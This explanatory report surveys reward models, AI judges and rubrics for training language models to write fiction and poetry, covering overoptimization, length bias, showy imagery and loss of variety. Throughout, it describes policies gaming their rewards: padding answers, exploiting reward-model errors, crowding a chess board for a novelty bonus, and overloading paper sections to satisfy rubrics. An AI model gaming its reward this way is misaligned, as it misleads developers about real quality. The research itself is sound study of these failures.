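The preferred English texts in the test average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. A few very long texts account for part of the difference, but the medians also differ, at about 960 words for the preferred texts and 790 for the rejected ones. A preference for longer texts could therefore have helped a model on this test.

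That possibility matters most for the one model that did very well. It writes out its reasoning before choosing a text, and it scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for this whole type of model, but two others of the same type scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so written reasoning evidently isn't enough by itself.

Poetry was only a small part of the test. The English percentages are consistent with a sample of 25 pairs, and most of the Chinese ones with a sample of 11. On 25 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 30% and 70%. The conventional reward models scored between 36% and 72% on English poems, so these results can't establish whether any of them judges poetry better than chance. The best model chose correctly in 92% of the English pairs, or 23 of 25, which is unlikely to be luck.

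### Does a better prediction make a better story?

A reward model's accuracy matters here because of the writing it helps produce, and Li and colleagues tested both. They collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that screenwriters had compared, and trained a reward model to write an analysis of both continuations before choosing one. As in RLVR on mathematics, the training included a reward of 1 for picking the recorded choice and −1 for picking the other. The team also added pairs for which several leading AI models agreed on the better continuation, whichever one came first.

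On 500 new pairs, this model matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Fein and colleagues, however, found that written reasoning reduced accuracy from about 78% to 72%. They trained their model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, while Li and colleagues also rewarded explanations that led to the right choice. That second stage added 5.2 points, so it may account for some of the difference between the results.

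GRPO needs a score for each story, but a model that compares two stories doesn't directly provide one. Li and colleagues therefore chose one story as a reference, at random, from each group the policy wrote. The reward model compared each of the other stories in the group with the reference, giving 1 to those that were better and −1 to those that were worse. GRPO could then calculate advantages from these scores as usual.

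People compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the newly trained policy to the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons and liked it less in 17.5%, with ties in the rest. In another comparison, people preferred the policy trained with the better reward model 62.7% of the time over one trained the same way with the Bradley-Terry model.

These results are the most direct evidence here that readers' judgments can work as a reward for creative writing. They also show that the reward model doesn't have to be highly accurate. If its mistakes were random, 68% accuracy would weaken the average update to about 36% of full strength without changing its direction. But a reward model's mistakes are rarely random, and a writing model trained hard against it can learn to exploit them.

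The policy also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%. This result can't be credited to the reward alone, because the policy had already been trained on a large collection of story-related text and about 5,000 excerpts from published novels before reinforcement learning.

### Preferences as multiple-choice questions

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, train a policy on preference pairs without using a reward model to score most training attempts. They show the policy a request and two responses, labeled A and B in random order. The policy reasons about the responses and picks one as better. A program gives it a reward of 1 if its choice matches the one marked as preferred by people or another source, and 0 otherwise.

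This trains the policy to judge writing, in the hope that it will also write better. At first, the policy's responses became very short, presumably because a multiple-choice question can be answered with a single letter. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by mixing in a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model.

With that addition, a model built for reasoning averaged 40.8 on seven tests of open-ended requests, compared with 37.5 after training on a reward model alone. On one creative writing test, it scored 75.7 instead of 69.5. A model without built-in reasoning gained only half a point on average and did slightly worse on the same writing test. The evaluation relied heavily on AI judges, so some of the improvement may reflect those judges' preferences.

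The gains don't seem to come just from having more preference data. Zhang and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a model directly to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and it averaged only 33.8. Working out why one response is better may therefore teach a model something that copying the better response doesn't.

The reward is verifiable because a program can compare the policy's letter with the one in the answer key without error. But the key records a reader's preference. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 whoever prepares the key, while another reader might have chosen differently between two poems. If a quarter of readers prefer the other poem and the key records the choice of one reader picked at random, training favors the majority's choice only half as strongly as it would if all readers agreed. If readers divide evenly, the key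 is random, even though the program still checks answers against it without error.

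## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a learned reward?

If a policy trains against a reward model for long enough, its score can keep rising after its writing has stopped improving, and eventually the writing can get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. DeepSeek-AI saw this with R1, when the reward went up while the model's programming results went down.

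Training also tends to make a policy's outputs more alike. That can happen even with an accurate reward model, so better scoring alone won't prevent it.

### How a policy finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model scores some poems too high and others too low. Because training makes high-scoring poems more likely, it favors the overrated ones. Suppose a poem's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount from poem to poem. A poem that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the error accounts for the other point. If both quality and error follow a bell curve, the real share of the lead is:

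variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has a third of the variance of the quality, for example, three quarters of the lead is real.

Random errors like these waste some of the training. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that such errors can't make quality fall, because a higher score still means a better poem on average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes.

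A model's answers get worse under hard training because a reward model is dependable only on texts like those it learned from. Suppose the answers in a set of preference pairs are between 100 and 400 words long, and readers usually prefer the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true in that range. Training then moves the policy to 600 words and later to 1,000. Readers never compared answers that long, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example and mention having seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

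A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality in the preference pairs, but a policy can add words without adding information.

Unlike AlphaZero's value estimate, a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so nothing corrects its scores on new kinds of text.

### Measuring the rise and fall

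To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's outputs throughout training, and asking people that often would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers to general requests and always marked the higher-scoring one as better.

Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The team then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which the policies never received as a reward. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following this formula:

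R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

*R* is the gain in the gold score since the start of training, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With a larger *b*, quality levels off and falls sooner. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5 for illustration.

| Distance (d) | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in true quality (R) |
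|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

Quality peaks at a distance of 2.72, with a gain of 1.36. At 7.39 the gain has fallen to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

These distances correspond to small changes in the probability of each word. At a KL divergence of 7.39, the policy's typical answer is about 1,600 times as probable as it was at the start. Over a 500-word answer, that is an average increase of only 1.5% per word. When the whole gain has disappeared, the average increase is still about 12% per word.

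Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. If *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from 2.72 to 4.48 and the gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't help.

Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

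Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall without training the policy. They used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The formula here is R(d) = d(a − b · d). The team chose it from runs with up to 1,000 answers per request and then tested it on 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data they already had.

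Training without a reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the team let the policy move a long way, it often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

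The gold model stands in for people, and its preferences count as true quality by definition, so the experiment can't detect cases where readers choose a text that isn't what they really want. For example, a person who picks the flashier of two poems after a few seconds adds an error that Gao and colleagues didn't measure. They also warn that their formulas may not hold for more capable policies that can manipulate a reward model.

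### Why a KL penalty didn't help

If a policy does damage by moving too far, an obvious defense is to make it pay for the distance. Developers subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that training maximizes:

reward − β × KL divergence

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting policy. Feng and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained their chess-puzzle model.

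Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different sizes. At any given distance, policies trained with a penalty scored higher on the smaller reward model than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would have.

A likely reason is that KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether the changes are good. The reward model still determines which texts become more likely, so a policy trained with a penalty moves toward the same overrated texts, just not as far. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, limits how much the policy can change at each step even without a separate penalty.

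Stopping early is still worthwhile. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, stopping at any distance between 1.6 and 4 preserves at least 90% of the greatest possible gain. But a developer who trains a model to write poems has no gold score for finding that range. As a precaution, DeepSeek-AI trained R1 on preference rewards only briefly.

Another option is to train in rounds, each time collecting new human comparisons of what the policy now writes and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate the potential gain, assuming every round follows the same curve. In the example, two rounds that each cover a distance of 2.72 would gain 2.72 in total, twice as much as one round. The researchers expect the calculation to fail if a developer divides training into too many short rounds. More rounds also require more human comparisons.

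### How much would more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for an idealized case in which the quality of the possible answers follows a bell curve. The greatest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

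*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is well below log *M*, the policy misses improvements that the comparisons could support, while raising *K* well above log *M* brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The best limit therefore grows with the amount of preference data, but slowly, because doubling the number of comparisons raises log *M* by only 0.69.

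The gain grows even more slowly than the limit. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the greatest possible gain by about 40%, because better answers become harder to find as the current best improves. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before.

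To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. The highest gold score followed the predicted curve closely as they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M without the square root fit about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The team selected or reweighted answers from an existing model instead of training one with reinforcement learning, and no people rated the results. Their proof gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak.

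If the formula also holds for human readers, a developer training a model to write poems could pay for hundreds of times as many comparisons and get only a modest improvement.

### Longer answers

A preference for longer answers is probably the easiest bias in a reward model to measure. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 answers and their scores from a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

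*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined how much reward models' bias toward longer answers affects training. In three settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. Training with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation. Longer answers may have been better in those settings, or the final evaluation may have shared the reward models' bias. Either way, much of what looked like learning from human preferences required no information about the content of the answers.

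Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily pick up a bias toward length from preference data. Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths of their Reddit stories to prevent this.

Some of this preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often value detail and sometimes ask for a long answer. A developer who removes every link between length and reward would also stop rewarding some of what readers want.

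Corrections can also make the problem worse. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model from the research institute AllenAI gave scores that had a correlation of 0.37 with response length on a standard test. An adjustment intended to reduce this bias raised the correlation to 0.44. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length in DPO, the policy still overoptimized, possibly more than before. They also found that smaller models relied more on length, which suggests that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that predicts which response is preferred.

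Formatting could cause the same problem. If readers prefer organized answers to messy ones, a reward model may learn to score headings and bullet points highly wherever they appear. A policy could then split a two-sentence reply into sections. The studies of length don't measure how often this happens.

### Showy imagery

Critics of AI fiction describe a similar exaggeration in its style. In a post called "Hydrogen Jukeboxes," the blogger Nostalgebraist analyzed stories by R1 and objected to their many "eyeball kicks," a term from the poet Allen Ginsberg. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an eyeball kick as a flashy phrase that grabs the reader's attention at once. Its examples come from R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound collects on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman's shadow unwinds from her feet and lies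 coiled under the kitchen table.

Astral Codex Ten also quotes a list of such habits compiled by Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath. The models keep attaching something abstract to something concrete, as with the jar of laughter. They reuse a few images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and overuse sentences of the form "not thing x, but thing y." When asked for another story, they mostly repeat the same things.

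A critic observed these habits but didn't measure how common they are or whether they increased during reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they arose because people with little training rated the models' stories and chose the ones that sounded most literary. That can't fully explain R1's habits, because DeepSeek-V3 judged R1's preference pairs in place of people, though an AI judge may have similar tastes. The habits may also have come from the many examples of writing that R1 was trained to imitate before its last round of reinforcement learning.

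The suggestion is still plausible for models trained on people's choices. A rater who compares two short stories may sincerely prefer the one with a striking image. Training then makes striking images more common, until one appears every few sentences in every story. Readers tire of them only at that point, but each comparison involves just two stories, so the raters' choices don't reflect this fatigue.

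People respond to poor measures in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan writer's memories of school English exams, where examiners rewarded impressive vocabulary. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked".

### Why one best poem isn't enough

Sameness would be a problem even if a reward model predicted readers' preferences perfectly. Training with a KL penalty has an ideal result that researchers can calculate, and Rafailov and colleagues give the formula:

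new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two poems, and their scores differ by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, about 62% of readers prefer the higher-scoring poem. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds in the higher-scoring poem's favor by e⁵, or about 148. The policy then writes that poem 99.3% of the time.

| β | Higher-scoring poem | Other poem |
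|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With β = 1, the policy writes the two poems in the same proportions as readers prefer them. As the penalty shrinks, even a moderate preference leads the policy to write the preferred poem almost every time. With no penalty, the ideal policy always writes the text with the highest score. Real training only approximates these results, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

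This behavior is right for Go, where choosing the better move every time wins more games, but it is a loss for poetry, because 38% of readers in the example would prefer the poem that the policy has almost stopped producing.

If two poems have equal scores, the formula preserves their starting proportions. An accurate reward model could therefore preserve some variety by giving equally good poems equal scores, but even a small error changes the proportions. With β = 0.1, wrongly scoring one poem 0.1 higher than the other turns an even split into 73% to 27% in its favor.

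### How similar are the outputs?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models repeat themselves. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and each model answered every request 50 times. To compare the answers, they used a program that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then calculates a similarity score from two such lists. The score is 1 for identical texts.

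In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

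The team also collected 25 human judgments on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed. They are therefore weakest at the judgments that would protect variety, because those require recognizing that different answers can be equally good.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions whether high similarity scores show that a model repeats the same ideas. Its tests of 15 mostly newer models found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, which is consistent with the original measurement. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which raises their score even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to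 a thief can score above 0.8.

In the original study's data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in general scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do repeat each other to some extent, even after allowing for their shared topic.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The share was 90% in answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so these figures probably overstate how repetitive models are in general.

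Nobody knows how often people would write about a river if given the same request. Rivers have been a common metaphor for time since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may partly reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison but didn't use them, because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Where the sameness comes from

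Jiang and colleagues didn't try to establish the cause, but other research points to preference training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that outputs were less varied after RLHF than after imitation alone. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes similar results by Liu, who found that imitation preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. However, TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, so repeating an answer isn't a fault if the answer is correct.

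The raters' own preferences may be part of the cause. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people comparing texts systematically favor the familiar one, and they report finding this bias in preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes evidence that raters tend to choose answers that a model was already likely to give before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts these choices perfectly will have the same bias, and collecting more choices of the same kind won't remove it.

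The formula for the ideal policy shows how a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose two poems are equally good, but the policy starts out writing the more familiar one 75% of the time. If 53% of readers choose the familiar poem just because it feels familiar, its score will be about 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, that more than triples the odds in its favor, and the policy ends up writing it about 91% of the time.

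Training doesn't always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that a model's output can also be more varied than the texts it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. Further training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. A model asked for one joke will usually give its most likely joke, but a list of five has to include at least four others.

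The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model to list many answers, and found that the simpler request did about as well or better. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the possible ones when it was asked for a list, and 78% with Zhang and colleagues' wording. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. A program can count the answers to these questions, so the comparison doesn't show which method produces more varied poems.

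Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés, and the similarity scores fell. The most common idea for each topic also dropped from 48% to about 34% of the answers that an AI labeler could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and far more answers went unclassified. The team didn't check whether the metaphors were any good, and a request for startling imagery may well produce more of the showy phrases that Nostalgebraist complained about.

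Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including DivPO, which selects rare but high-quality answers for the model to learn from, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. These methods address the cause more directly than rewording a request does, and users don't have to do anything. But a novelty score is another proxy that a policy can exploit, just as the chess-puzzle model got its bonus for varied output by crowding the board.

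## Can an AI judge with a rubric assess writing well enough to train on?

Developers can also use a language model as an *AI judge*, which scores a text or picks the better of two. The judge usually works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as whether the characters have believable goals. Unlike the standards a reward model infers from readers' choices, these criteria are stated in words, so a developer can read them and change one that causes trouble.

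The judge may write no better than the model being trained, and in some experiments it is a copy of that model. In either case, training on its judgments can improve the model only if judging is easier than writing.

### Why judging might be easier

Many readers can recognize a gripping story without being able to write one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this advantage in a way that they can measure in a language model. They assume that every response has a quality between 0 and 1, and they compare two averages:

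- *G* is the average quality of a response when the model writes just one.
- *V* is the average quality of the response that the model picks when it writes several and chooses the best.

The *generation-verification gap* is V − G. If it is positive, the model can pick out responses better than the ones it typically writes.

The team looked for this gap in two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. It preferred the chosen stories more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. Because the test used GPT-5.2's preferences to measure quality, it shows that a small model's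 preferences partly match a stronger model's, but not that either model's preferences match those of readers.

For a choice between two responses, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap is a product:

gap = average difference in quality × judging skill

A judge's skill is how far its success rate is above 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot in quality. Suppose two drafts have qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, so its skill is 0.2. Picking at random would give an average quality of 0.50, and the judge's picks give 0.54. The gap of 0.04 is the judge's skill multiplied by the 0.2 difference in quality between the drafts.

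Under idealized assumptions, a small training update raises the policy's average quality in proportion to this gap. The formula also shows how training can stall. If all the drafts become equally good, or nearly identical, there is little or no difference in quality for the judge to detect. If the drafts differ but the judge can't tell which is better, its skill is zero. If the policy has learned to write what the judge overrates, the judge picks the worse draft more often than the better one, so its skill is negative and training makes the writing worse.

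### From one check to many criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, and the reward is the fraction of the total points that the response earns. Suppose a rubric for a eulogy gives 5 points for an accurate account of the person's life, 3 for a specific anecdote and 2 for a fitting close. A eulogy that lacks only the anecdote earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

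Under this formula, a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. For the sum of the primes below 20, the criterion would be that the final answer is 77. The same formula applies to a eulogy, but a program can check for 77, while a judge has to decide whether the eulogy's ending is fitting.

Rubrics can also help when a correct answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports an experiment in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

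Kimi K2, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own responses to requests without a checkable answer. It compared them in pairs using rubrics, some of which targeted known forms of reward hacking. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, so that practice at recognizing correct answers would improve its other judgments. Such practice may make a judge more careful, but math problems can't show that it overrates a certain kind of poem.

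### Training against a fixed rubric

Motwani and colleagues tried the rubric method on short fiction, using the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Their rubric had 13 criteria, including a coherent plot, believable characters, natural dialogue and originality. The judge read the whole rubric and gave each story one score.

The training reward rose steadily to near its maximum. Meanwhile, the policy's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, went up and down without a consistent rise. The finished model won 57.5% of comparisons, so training had helped a little, but the reward greatly exaggerated the improvement.

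The stories also became more repetitive, and some contained fragments of other languages or strings of symbols. One sentence describes a reporter who had covered small-town oddities for "__+#", where the number of years should be. A judge that scored plot and character evidently didn't take off enough points to discourage these faults.

In another experiment, the team trained each model for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion improved throughout, but overall story quality improved only until about step 100 and then declined, much as true quality rises and then falls when a model is trained against a reward model.

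### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues based their method, Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), on this result. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, about when the previous one stops helping. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

| Training steps | Newest criterion | Its weight | Weight of each older criterion |
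|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Following the prompt | 100% | – |
| 100–199 | Plot | 50% | 50% |
| 200–299 | Characters | 50% | 25% |
| 300–399 | Tension and stakes | 50% | 16.7% |
| 1,200–1,299 | Originality | 50% | 4.2% |

The older criteria stay in the reward so that the policy keeps meeting them. The policy also has less time to exploit any one criterion's weaknesses before the target changes.

RcRL also replaces scores with comparisons. The policy writes eight stories for the same prompt, and the judge, a copy of the model from before training, compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven it beats. Suppose plot is the newest criterion and following the prompt is the only older one. A story that beats six of the others on plot and two on following the prompt earns ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 2/7, or about 0.57.

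These comparisons keep the reward informative as the policy improves. If a judge gives eight good stories 9 out of 10 each, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A judge that compares the stories still has to choose between them, although its choices may be little better than chance if the stories are equally good. The average reward is always one half instead of rising toward a maximum, so a developer has to test separately whether the stories are getting better.

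Judging one criterion at a time also makes it clearer what earned the reward. By the team's calculation, a single overall choice based on 13 equally important criteria carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a separate comparison would. But separate judging requires many more comparisons. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so by the last stage the judge has to make at least 364 comparisons for every prompt.

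### What RcRL achieved

The team trained versions with and without each part of the method to find out which mattered. FictionBench, the test in the table, uses GPT-5.2 to compare a trained model's stories with the untrained model's.

| Criteria | How the judge assigned rewards | Comparisons won on FictionBench |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | A score for each story | 57.5% |
| All from the start | Comparisons in pairs | 69.6% |
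| One added every 100 steps | A score for each story | 55.7% |
| One added every 100 steps | Comparisons in pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Introducing the criteria gradually added about four more points, a small difference on a test with 40 pairs of stories. On another writing test, the version with all the criteria from the start did slightly better. The gradual schedule did more to preserve variety. Entropy was 93% of its starting value after the full training run, but without the schedule it fell to 83% within 300 steps.

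The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter much. The team had put the basics of storytelling first and originality last, but three random orders did as well or better, winning between 73.9% and 81.0% of comparisons.

On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the gradual schedule by contrast brought most of the gain, and comparing answers in pairs added little. Motwani and colleagues say this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can score fairly consistently whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but has more trouble deciding whether a plot deserves a 7 or an 8.

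Human readers confirmed the improvement in fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story, and they preferred RcRL's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of the pairs. No person had rated anything during training, so this is good evidence that an AI judge's preferences can reflect some of what readers care about.

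However, the model started from a low level. It has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the annotators didn't compare its stories with human ones. On FictionBench, RcRL raised the model's share of wins against the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters from 1.8% to 27.9%, so the larger model was still clearly better without any of this training. RcRL helped larger models more, but the team tried it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well it would work on the strongest models.

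The improvement also depended on the judge. On a third writing test, the rubric score given by GPT-5.2 rose from 45.4 to 50.1, while the score given by Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 40.8 to 40.0. Yet when Claude compared the stories directly, it preferred RcRL's 59.2% of the time. So the same judge can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether it scores stories or compares them.

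### A stronger judge and a human example

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) kept a fixed rubric but used a stronger judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six qualities, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and deducts points for ten kinds of fault. For each prompt, the model being trained writes five stories, and a published human story is added to the group. The human story usually scores higher than the model's, so training also makes the model more likely to produce the human story's wording.

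Models trained for the positive qualities wrote overwrought prose, so the researchers changed the reward to deduct points for it. Shorter stories also tended to score too high because the judge had fewer sentences to find faults in.

GPT-5.4 scored the results on the same rubric, where a negative total means that the faults outweighed the qualities.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Rubric score |
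|---|---|
| None | 18.5 |
| Imitation of the human stories | −60.6 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 |
| GRPO with a human story in each group | 52.1 |

Ordinary GRPO produced nearly all of the gain. The model got much better by practicing with a judge but much worse by imitating about 1,400 good stories. The team ran each version only once, so the 2.4-point difference between the two versions of GRPO may be due to chance.

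In a blind test with 60 prompts, two readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half. They rated it about equal to a model three times its size. They also complained about jargon and about language that seemed to "try hard," so the deduction had not eliminated the overwrought prose.

GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 on this rubric and the published human stories 68.7. A judge may favor its own style, but Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4's stories above the human ones when it compared them in pairs. If the judges are wrong, training on their scores would teach a model to write stories less like the published ones and more like GPT-5.4's.

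### Judges that preferred the model to the expert

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges assess writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta. They took well-written research papers and removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion. A language model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length, and an AI judge chose between the replacement and the original. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 took turns as writer and judge.

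Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the section, the model's version scored higher every time.

The Meta team traced this to the rubrics, which listed the specific claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model can satisfy such a list by packing a summary of the whole paper into every section. The human authors lost points for every detail they left out, even though most of those details belonged in other sections. A policy trained on these rubrics would have learned to overload each section with details.

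The researchers call the model's version worse because experts wrote the original, but no readers compared the two in this test. The team also relied on an AI model's ratings to choose the papers, taking the 13 rated highest out of 400. For later experiments on stories and Wikipedia articles, the team used human judgments of quality instead, choosing novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners and articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly.

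### Learning a rubric from expert texts

The Meta team's remedy is *reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics*, or RL-XAR. It assumes that expert texts are better than a model's and looks for criteria that agree:

1. An instruction tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given passage, with four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's text and a model's text.
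3. Another language model sees the scores, the judge's reasons and the worst failures. It rewrites the instruction so that the experts' lead will grow "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells."
4. The process repeats several times, and the team keeps the best version of the instruction.

After seven rounds with sections from eight papers, the team checked the result on five other papers. The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. About three quarters of the change in the gap between them came from the lower scores for the model's sections.

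The best instruction gives the most weight to staying within the section's purpose. An abstract may describe the findings only in general terms, and a related work section must not mention the paper's own method. A single small violation caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10. Leaving out details that belong elsewhere does not lower the score.

These are recognizable principles of good academic writing, but the instruction is very strict about them. The abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* gives the 70.5% preference rate and two other exact results, so it would lose points. Many researchers would rather have those figures in the abstract.

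### What the new rubrics achieved

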